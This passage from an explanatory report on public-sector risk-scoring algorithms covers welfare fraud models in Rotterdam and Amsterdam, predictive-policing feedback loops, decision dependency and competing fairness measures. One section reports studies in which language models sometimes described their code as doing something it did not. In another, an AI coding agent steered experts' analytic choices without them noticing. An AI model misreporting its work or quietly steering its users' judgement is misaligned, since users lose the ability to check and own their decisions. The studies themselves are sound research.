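None of this shows whether these groups broke the rules more often. The journalists asked the city for the results of its investigations, broken down by group, and it refused. But the city's evaluation found that on some measures the model did little better than random selection, so it is hard to argue that the high scores accurately reflected people's conduct. The Pulitzer Center reports that Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its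 data could bias its results.

The city could have found some of the problems before launch. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the list of inputs was enough to warn anyone who knew that Dutch welfare officials had long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion. The list included language courses, neighbourhood, household composition and past partners. Reading such a list can help identify where to look, but it can't measure how inaccurate the labels are.

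To check this, the city needed to record why it had opened each case. It could then have compared how often it found breaches among people picked at random and among people investigated after a tip, separately for men, women, parents and young people. Rotterdam kept picking some people at random while the model was running, so it may well have had the data, though perhaps too few cases for the smaller groups. The imaginary benefits office could do the same with one extra field in its case files and a few random checks each week.

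### Records of enforcement

Even complete crime records can mislead if they reflect police activity rather than how much crime people commit. Police arrest people where they patrol, and they record many drug offences only because an officer was there to see them. If a department sends patrols wherever its records show the most crime, it creates a feedback loop, because the extra patrols record more crime in the same places.

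Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The department has ten patrols, and each finds five offences a month. Last month, for no good reason, six patrols went to North and four to South, so the records show 30 offences in North and 20 in South. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it will again send six to North and four to South, and the same imbalance will continue each month. If it instead sends all ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, South will have no recorded crime from the next month on.

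Reports from residents weaken the loop. Suppose residents in each district also report 20 offences a month that no patrol would have found. If *s* is North's share of the patrols this month, its share of recorded crime, and therefore of next month's patrols, is:

(50*s* + 20) / 90

North's share of patrols falls from 60% to 56%, then 53%, and approaches 50%, but only because residents of both districts report equally often. If people in North report 30 offences a month and people in South, who trust the police less, report 10, North's share of patrols climbs to 75%, matching its share of reports, and stays there regardless of how much crime each district has.

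In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested for this kind of loop with police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran the records through a published predictive policing algorithm and compared the places it picked with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared fairly evenly spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poorer neighbourhoods with many non-white residents, where police had already recorded most drug crime. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the predictions became more concentrated in the same places.

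This was a simulation, and drug crime is close to the worst case, because victims seldom report it. Victims report burglary and car theft more often, and defenders of predictive policing say that departments should use it for crimes like these. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of the company that sold the algorithm, and two colleagues analysed a randomised field trial in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols directed by the algorithm and patrols directed by human analysts. The algorithm therefore did not make the existing pattern noticeably worse, but the analysts also worked from police records, so they and the algorithm could have shared the same bias.

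Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a safer proxy than arrests in general. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues examined this in 2021 by comparing how often violent incidents led to an arrest when the offender was Black and when the offender was white, using a decade of police data from 16 American states. The size and direction of the gap depended on the kind of crime and its circumstances, and arrest rates varied widely from place to place. An agency therefore can't repair arrest data with one correction factor for each racial group. The study leaves out crimes the police never learned of.

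Removing a sensitive input does not correct a biased label either. The Dutch police tested their Crime Anticipation System using the share of residents with a "non-western migration background" to predict where crime would happen. They dropped this input before the national launch in 2017, but van Schie and colleagues note that the model still relied on past reports, which human biases had shaped.

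The simplest way to detect this fault is to divide the number of cases an agency found by the amount of searching it did. In the example, North has 30 recorded offences and South has 20, but both districts have five per patrol. This method requires a log of patrol hours, and it can mislead if patrols deter crime or find the easiest offences first. A survey that asks residents about crimes they have suffered provides a second measure that does not depend on where officers went. Benefit and tax offices can count errors per check instead of per resident, provided they compare cases they selected in the same way.

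### When a decision changes the outcome

Decision dependency, the effect of past decisions on the recorded outcomes, can make a model rank groups in the wrong order. For example, a child protection office might receive reports about two types of family. It can investigate a report and offer help, or close the case. Six months later, it records whether anyone has reported the family again (a re-referral).

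| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of families investigated | 80% | 20% |
| Re-referrals after an investigation | 10% | 20% |
| Re-referrals without an investigation | 50% | 30% |
| Re-referrals in the records as a whole | 18% | 28% |

The last row is an average of the two rows above it, weighted by how often the office investigated:

Type 1: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Type 2: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 28%

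A model that predicts the records perfectly will rank type 2 as riskier. But a screener deciding whether to close a case needs to know what will happen if the office does nothing, and in that case type 1 is riskier, at 50% against 30%. Type 1 families look safe in the records because the office usually stepped in and its help usually worked.

Suppose the office receives reports about 1,000 families of each type and can investigate 1,000 families in all.

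| Whom the office investigates | Type 1 re-referrals | Type 2 re-referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of type 1 and 200 of type 2, as before | 180 | 280 | 460 |
| All of type 2, following the model | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| All of type 1, by risk without an investigation | 100 | 300 | 400 |

If the office follows the model, re-referrals rise by about half. Retraining the model on the latest year's records would not solve the problem. After a year of investigating only type 2, the records would show 50% for type 1 and 20% for type 2, so the new model would rank the families correctly. The office would then investigate type 1, the records would show 10% for type 1 and 30% for type 2, and the next model would rank them incorrectly again. The office would alternate between 700 and 400 re-referrals, even though each model accurately described the previous year.

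Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write the difference in mathematical notation. X is what the office knows about a family when it decides whether to investigate. T is 1 if the office investigates and 0 if it doesn't. Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the family would have without an investigation. E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among families with".

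- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome under past decisions, 18% for type 1 and 28% for type 2.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome without an investigation, 50% and 30%.

An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X]. The office wants E[Y(0) | X], but it never sees Y(0) for a family that it investigated. It can estimate this from the records only under four assumptions:

- *Consistency*: for a family that the office did not investigate, the recorded outcome is the outcome without an investigation, so Y = Y(0).
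- *No interference*: investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome. This could fail if the office helps one household and its relatives next door benefit too.
- *Conditional ignorability*: among families with the same X, whether the office investigated has nothing to do with how they would have fared without an investigation. This fails if screeners act on something that never reaches the data, such as fear in a caller's voice.
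- *Overlap*: for every kind of family that the model will score, the office left some uninvestigated. This fails in Allegheny County for reports of abuse, since state law requires the county to investigate them all.

If all four hold, the calculation takes two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step uses ignorability, because it treats the uninvestigated families as typical of all families with the same X. The second uses consistency. In practice, the developers can either train the model on just the uninvestigated families, or train it on all families with the decision as an input and then set that input to "not investigated" for every prediction.

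Another method gives each uninvestigated family more weight the smaller the share of its type that was left uninvestigated. The office left 200 of the 1,000 type 1 families uninvestigated, so each counts as five. Of those 200, 100 were re-referred, and 100 × 5 = 500, or 50% of 1,000. The office left 800 of the 1,000 type 2 families uninvestigated, so each counts as 1.25. Of those 800, 240 were re-referred, and 240 × 1.25 = 300, or 30%.

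The comparison between the two types depends mostly on ignorability. Without that assumption, the office knows only that 100 of the 200 uninvestigated type 1 families were reported again. It doesn't know how the other 800 would have fared without help, so the true rate for type 1 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. For type 2, the range is 24% to 44%. Because the ranges overlap, the office cannot tell from the records alone which type is riskier.

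No test on the same records can prove that ignorability holds, but an office can look for signs that it fails. If reports go to whichever screener is free, strict and lenient screeners should receive similar families. Lenient screeners close cases that strict ones would have investigated, and the outcomes of those cases give some idea of what happens without an investigation. Staff can also reread a sample of files and note what influenced each decision but was not recorded in the database.

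An office can check for decision dependency by drawing up the first table above for its own main groups. A group that gets a lot of help and has a low recorded risk is a warning sign, especially if the order of the groups changes once the office separates the people it helped from those it did not. The problem may be smaller in a benefits office, because an investigation doesn't change whether last month's payment was correct. It matters more if the model predicts future errors, since a claimant staff have just visited may report the next change on time.

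### Asking a language model to write the code

Analysts now often ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write their modelling code. Zhang and Coston tested whether this code deals with decision dependency. They gave 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a prediction task, a list of the data's columns and ten example rows, and asked for code and an explanation. They repeated this with seven levels of guidance and collected 9,240 responses.

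The tasks came from three settings. In child welfare, the model had to predict re-referral, using invented records based on Allegheny County's. In health care, it had to predict patients' costs, using the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. In employment, it had to predict earnings, using the records of an American job training programme and a comparison group. In each setting, the right target was the outcome that would have occurred without the intervention. Another language model graded the responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. For the newer models, the two sets of grades matched on 104 of 105 judgements about whether the code predicted the right target.

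The table gives the share of responses whose code did so. The older models date from before September 2026.

| What the request explained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the decision affects outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
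| The exact target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A plain description of the setting was enough for the newer models. An official with no statistical training could write one if they realised that past decisions had affected the records. The newer models can evidently use the method but often do not unless the request mentions the problem. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on the employment dataset because researchers have used it for decades to study the effects of interventions.

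Reading a model's explanation is a poor substitute for checking its code. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the accompanying code did not account for this. The figure was 40% in health care and 14% in employment. Many of these responses included a warning that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, so a careful reader would have noticed the problem, but in health care only 25 of 60 did. The older models' explanations sometimes described the code as predicting risk without an intervention when it did something else. This was rare among the newer models.

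A model can write correct code without mentioning assumptions that would undermine the method if they were false. When Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, the newer models named at least one of the necessary assumptions in 21% of responses, and the older ones in 2%. The other responses would not have prompted an analyst to ask whether screeners had acted on information missing from the data.

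The experiment used short requests and mostly synthetic data, and nobody ran the code or watched an analyst work with it. In a real project an analyst might notice the problem after a few exchanges. The tests also covered only one fault. The health care task, for example, still used cost as a proxy for need.

### Whose choice of outcome

An analyst who uses a language model is expected to catch what it misses. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still decides what to measure. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 people experienced in estimating programme effects. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether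 to expand or end it.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four choices that had no single right answer. One was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Farms that buy a lot of fertiliser might do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned a side.

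Across the four choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the outcome measure alone, they picked it 92% of the time, according to Zhang and Coston. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

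The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But the options it had favoured in the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. That analysis was exploratory, but its result fits the pattern in the tax and hospital cases.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself. The agent was instructed to take a side, and the analysts were new to farming. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, adds that nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Caseworkers who know their field might resist the agent more. But analysts who already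 held a view switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them.

In a separate check, an agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91% of runs, so many agencies using the same agent could end up with the same outcome measure without anyone having argued for it. KIberblick suggests that analysts write down which option they favour before they consult the agent, then ask it for the best case for the other option. For a public body, that means agreeing on the target before anyone opens the coding tool.

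### Bank deposits counted as income

A record can also measure the wrong thing in a system that makes no predictions. In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about US$23) a month, for people with no income and no other grant. The South African Social Security Agency automatically checked applicants against their bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

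In April 2022 new regulations required people to apply online and in many cases made the automated result final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. The government also cut the grant's budget by billions of rand. A budget report would show this as a saving, but it would not distinguish people who lost the grant because they had found work from people who lost it because a cousin had sent them money for a funeral.

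Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that the judge, Leonard Twala, saw an "ulterior purpose" in the system's design. If he is right, counting every deposit served the goal of paying fewer people, even though it was a poor measure of need.

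The government appealed, arguing that expanding the grant as the court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, which the Treasury said was unaffordable (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). That is a serious argument about how many people the state can support, but a loan is still not income. A government that can afford fewer grants could lower the income limit openly, so that voters and courts could judge it. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later. About 8 million people were receiving the grant by then.

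*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the appeal hearing, the two organisations said database errors had wrongly excluded 33% of people and officials had rejected 99% of appeals. An appeal that relies on the same bank records and databases as the original decision will nearly always reach the same answer, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that an agency's checks are accurate. The agency could find out more by randomly selecting a few hundred refused applications, asking each applicant what the deposits were for, and having someone who had not seen the automated result decide whether the deposits were income.

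## Choosing the fairness measure and the groups to test

An agency that wants to know whether its risk score treats groups fairly has to choose a measure to compare across them, and different measures can show different groups being harmed. Many agencies never make such a comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups more often than others, and the French social security agency CNAF admitted that it had never audited its model for bias. The article is mainly about Amsterdam, which did run such tests and let outsiders examine the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have independently evaluated comparatively few of the systems that public bodies use.

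### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

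In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its own staff. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

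Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact added to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

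The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from selective labels. More than 50% of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

### Four ways to compare two groups

*Group fairness measures* are numbers that an agency calculates separately for each group and then compares. The table gives four of them for the first version of Smart Check. A "wrong flag" here is an application that the model flagged but a human reviewer saw no need to investigate.

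| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who seems worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags ÷ everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged share of the group | Wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ everyone with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

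Researchers call equality on the first measure *statistical parity*. The second measure is the *false discovery rate*, which is 100% minus the hit rate. Lighthouse Reports calls the third measure the *false positive share*.

A Dutch applicant could correctly complain that the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch people. A non-Dutch applicant with a sound application could reply, also correctly, that the model was 70% more likely to flag her than a Dutch applicant whose application was also sound. Even measures that show the same group to be worse off can give gaps of different sizes. The gap is 70% by the false positive rate and 29% by the wrongly flagged share.

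The measures differ because the groups have different *base rates*, meaning the share of applications that reviewers thought worth investigating. The table is enough to work these out. Dividing the wrongly flagged share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group with nothing to investigate:

Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40%, so the base rate is about 60%

Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate is about 47%

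With the base rates, it is possible to fill in what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

The model found 59% of the non-Dutch applications that were worth investigating and 44% of the Dutch ones. So it was also more likely to miss a faulty application from a Dutch applicant.

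These base rates may exaggerate the real difference between the groups. They are much closer to the rate in the training data than to the 7% of people whom staff normally flagged, and they count reviewers' judgements. If reviewers found fault more readily with a non-Dutch person's file, the base rate for non-Dutch applicants would be too high and some wrong flags would count as correct.

### The dispute over COMPAS

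The best-known argument about fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their records over the next two years. They found that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score was equally likely to be right for both groups.

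Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong together. She connected them with an equation that holds for any group and any set of flags:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for the hit rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the model finds, or 100% minus the false negative rate. The figures from Amsterdam fit:

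Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 = 0.439

Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 = 0.258

The published rates are 43.88% and 25.86%, and the small difference in the second line comes from rounding.

In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Suppose a score had a hit rate of 60% and flagged 60% of reoffenders in each group. By the equation, it would wrongly flag 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of the white ones. Northpointe could have altered the score to narrow that gap, but only by giving up equal hit rates or missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

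The false positive rate matters most when a flag leads to a penalty. Chouldechova calculated how much heavier the average penalty is for blameless people in one group than in another by multiplying the extra penalty for a high score by the difference in false positive rates. If an investigation in Amsterdam delayed a payment by 21 days, blameless non-Dutch applicants would on average wait nearly four days longer than blameless Dutch applicants (21 × (43.88% − 25.86%)).

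### What the impossibility result rules out

The equation leads to what researchers call the impossibility theorem. If two groups have different base rates, no model can have the same hit rate, false positive rate and false negative rate in both, unless every flag is right or every flag is wrong. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related result for scores instead of flags at about the same time.

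The theorem is about exact equality on particular measures. It does not support the claim by Lighthouse Reports, which compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Three of the four measures in the Amsterdam table can be equal at once, whatever the base rates. If a model flags 40% of each group and wrongly flags 14% of all applicants in each group, then 35% of the flags in each group are wrong. Only the false positive rates would differ, at about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

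A better model can also narrow every gap. For example, with base rates of 60% and 47%, a hypothetical model finds 45% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 50% of the Dutch ones.

| Measure | First model: non-Dutch and Dutch | Gap | Imaginary model: non-Dutch and Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% and 34.6% | 18.5 | 35.0% and 31.5% | 3.5 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33.3% and 39.6% | 6.3 | 22.9% and 25.4% | 2.5 |
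| Wrongly flagged share of the group | 17.7% and 13.7% | 4.0 | 8.0% and 8.0% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 43.9% and 25.9% | 18.0 | 20.0% and 15.1% | 4.9 |

This model is mathematically possible, but it would have to recognise faulty Dutch applications much better than Smart Check did, which may not be achievable in practice.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that agencies rarely need exact equality, and that a difference of a few points often does no harm. They asked how many combinations of error rates become possible if an agency accepts such differences. For false positives, false negatives and accuracy, the answer is a short formula. If t is the largest difference the agency will accept and d is the difference in base rates, the possible share of all combinations is:

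4t/d − 4t²/d²

The formula applies when t is at most half of d. If base rates differ by 13 points, as in Amsterdam, an agency that accepts gaps of up to 5 points can choose from 95% of all combinations. That share falls to 28% if the agency accepts gaps of only 1 point, and to zero if it requires exact equality.

The hit rate is more useful than accuracy when an agency can act on only a few cases. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for the hit rate, so they counted the possible combinations by computer. They found many when the agency accepted gaps of 5 percentage points and the base rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, and the most when base rates were near 50%.

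Bell and colleagues also looked for examples in real data. In results from a Ukrainian maths exam, where the base rates were 40% for rural pupils and 28% for urban ones, they could meet all three fairness conditions at once when selecting between 5% and 90% of the pupils. In a German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, they found no selection that met all three. These searches used the true outcomes, so they show that a fair selection exists but not that a developer could train a model to make it.

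Chouldechova found that requiring COMPAS to have equal hit rates and equal false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, but that accepting slightly different hit rates allowed a wide range of error rates. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) describes a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions to improve several conflicting measures together, with little loss of performance. An agency should therefore decide how large a gap it would accept on each measure, and test whether its data allow it to stay within those gaps, before it concludes that it must give up all but one measure.

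### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam chose to measure the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should carry more of that burden than another. They decided against using the share of flags that were wrong because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

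This argument is sensible for a system where being flagged can only harm a person. In a programme that offers help, such as extra tutoring or nursing care, the bigger worry is missing someone who needs it, and Bell and colleagues suggest comparing false negative rates. DWP faces the same choice when it tests its model for Universal Credit advances.

But the city's measure counts wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in their group, including people whose applications do need investigating. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15% of each group. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, it wrongly flags 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of blameless Dutch ones. The model would pass the city's test even though blameless non-Dutch applicants would face a higher risk of being flagged.

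How much the choice between these two measures matters depends on how common faulty applications really are. With base rates of 7% and 5%, a wrongly flagged share of 15% in each group means a false positive rate of about 16% in both. So the choice mattered a good deal on the city's test data but would hardly have mattered in daily use if the true base rates were that low.

The measure also doesn't capture how many people are wrongly flagged overall. A model that wrongly flagged 40% of each group would be perfectly fair by this test, even though it would be far worse for everyone.

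### Testing the model and the caseworkers

The city first ran Smart Check on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

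The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies seldom do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. The Pulitzer Center reports that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Without this baseline, the city would have compared its model with an ideal that its own staff did not meet. The baseline has a weakness, though, because it depends on investigators' judgments about which flags were wrong. If investigators were quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's file, they would confirm more of the caseworkers' suspicions about foreigners, and the caseworkers would seem to make most of their mistakes with Dutch applicants. To check this, the city could have given investigators a sample of files with names and nationalities removed.

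### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model's bias by nationality, the developers used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

Suppose the training data has 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western people and 40 of the Western are labelled "worth investigating". One standard way to set the weights is to aim for the average, 50 in each group.

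| | Cases | Weight of each case | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality is no longer connected with the label, so a fact such as the number of addresses can't get a high score just because it is more common among people from abroad.

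This worked on the city's test data. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The trade-off occurred in this case, although the theorem does not make it inevitable.

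### Groups left uncorrected

The developers reweighted only by nationality and did not try to correct differences by sex, age or parenthood. After reweighting, the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men. Lighthouse Reports asked the city to run the same tests for parents and found that the original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children. Reweighting widened that gap. A city spokesperson later said that the city's own bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

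Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could pass a test for each characteristic and still discriminate against a combination of them. Suppose there are equal numbers of applicants in four groups, and the model wrongly flags these shares of each:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Non-Dutch | 10% | 20% | 15% |
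| Average | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Non-Dutch women are twice as likely as non-Dutch men to face a needless investigation, but testing by sex alone or by nationality alone shows no difference.

Testing combinations of characteristics makes fairness harder to achieve. Bell and colleagues show that base rates usually differ more between combined groups than between the larger groups they belong to, which leaves fewer ways to satisfy several measures together. The groups are also smaller, so chance affects the results more. An agency that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance threshold can expect about one false alarm even if its model is perfectly fair. It makes sense to choose the most important combinations before looking at the results, based on who has been harmed by similar systems. Given earlier Dutch scandals, parents and migrant women would have been near the top of such a list.

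An agency needs to know people's nationality or sex to run these tests, even if the model never uses them. If it lacks that information, it can use software to look for clusters of similar cases that an algorithm treats differently from the rest. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applies this method to a simple risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used in its checks on students from 2012 to 2023. The profile had contributed to indirect discrimination. Someone still has to work out who the people in a cluster are and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

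### The pilot

In 2023 Smart Check began scoring applications from people who could be investigated as a result. It scored nearly 1,600. It was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

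Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It says that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures for the model's performance. Lighthouse Reports published the data behind its analysis, so its account of the model's performance is more convincing.

However, "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. If it had instead wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would arise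 by chance only about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias but could not establish whether a moderate one was real.

The excess of flags is easier to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are worth investigating will overestimate the risk in a population where few are. Suppose the true share among ordinary applications was 7%, as the caseworkers' flags would suggest. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. These need adjusting for the real population:

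1.27 × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%

So the model may have been sending people to investigators when the chance of a problem was less than one in ten. To flag only applications with a real chance above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These estimates assume that the two populations differ only in how many faulty applications they contain, which is probably not quite true, but they suggest how large the error was. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

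Sources give different dates for the end of the project. The Algorithm Register gives September 2023, shortly after the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping it, and council members agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the autumn of 2024, but this is almost certainly a mistake for 2023, because the same passage places the end nearly a year after the reporting began, and the journalists sent their first request to the city in January 2023.

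### A technical failure, a wrong goal or a working safeguard

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the problems could be fixed and wanted about 12 more months of testing. The threshold problem supports his view, since a simple correction would have reduced the number of flags. It is less clear that the reversed bias could have been fixed, because nobody established what caused it. The applicants may have changed since the training data was collected, the reweighting may have gone too far, or some of the gap may have been due to chance. The city could have looked for the cause at little risk by having the model score applications in the background while caseworkers kept making the decisions.

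De Zwart thought no amount of testing would have helped. He said the city had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend but had continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project for similar reasons. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. None of the four measures can resolve his objection, because they compare how a system distributes wrong suspicions, not whether it should look for suspects at all. Better results in the pilot would have made the search less harmful to the people it affected, but would not have resolved his objection either.

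The pilot can also count as a safeguard that worked. The city set conditions in advance, tried the model on a limited number of people, published what it was doing and stopped when it could not rule out discrimination. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. That is a lot of money for a system nobody uses, but far less than the harm Dutch authorities did by wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

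This reading is convincing about the model but weaker as a judgement on how Amsterdam treats applicants, because stopping the pilot returned the decisions to caseworkers whom the city had itself found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Wang and colleagues reply that a model applies one fixed answer to everyone. That is a reason to test caseworkers differently, but it does not justify leaving them untested.

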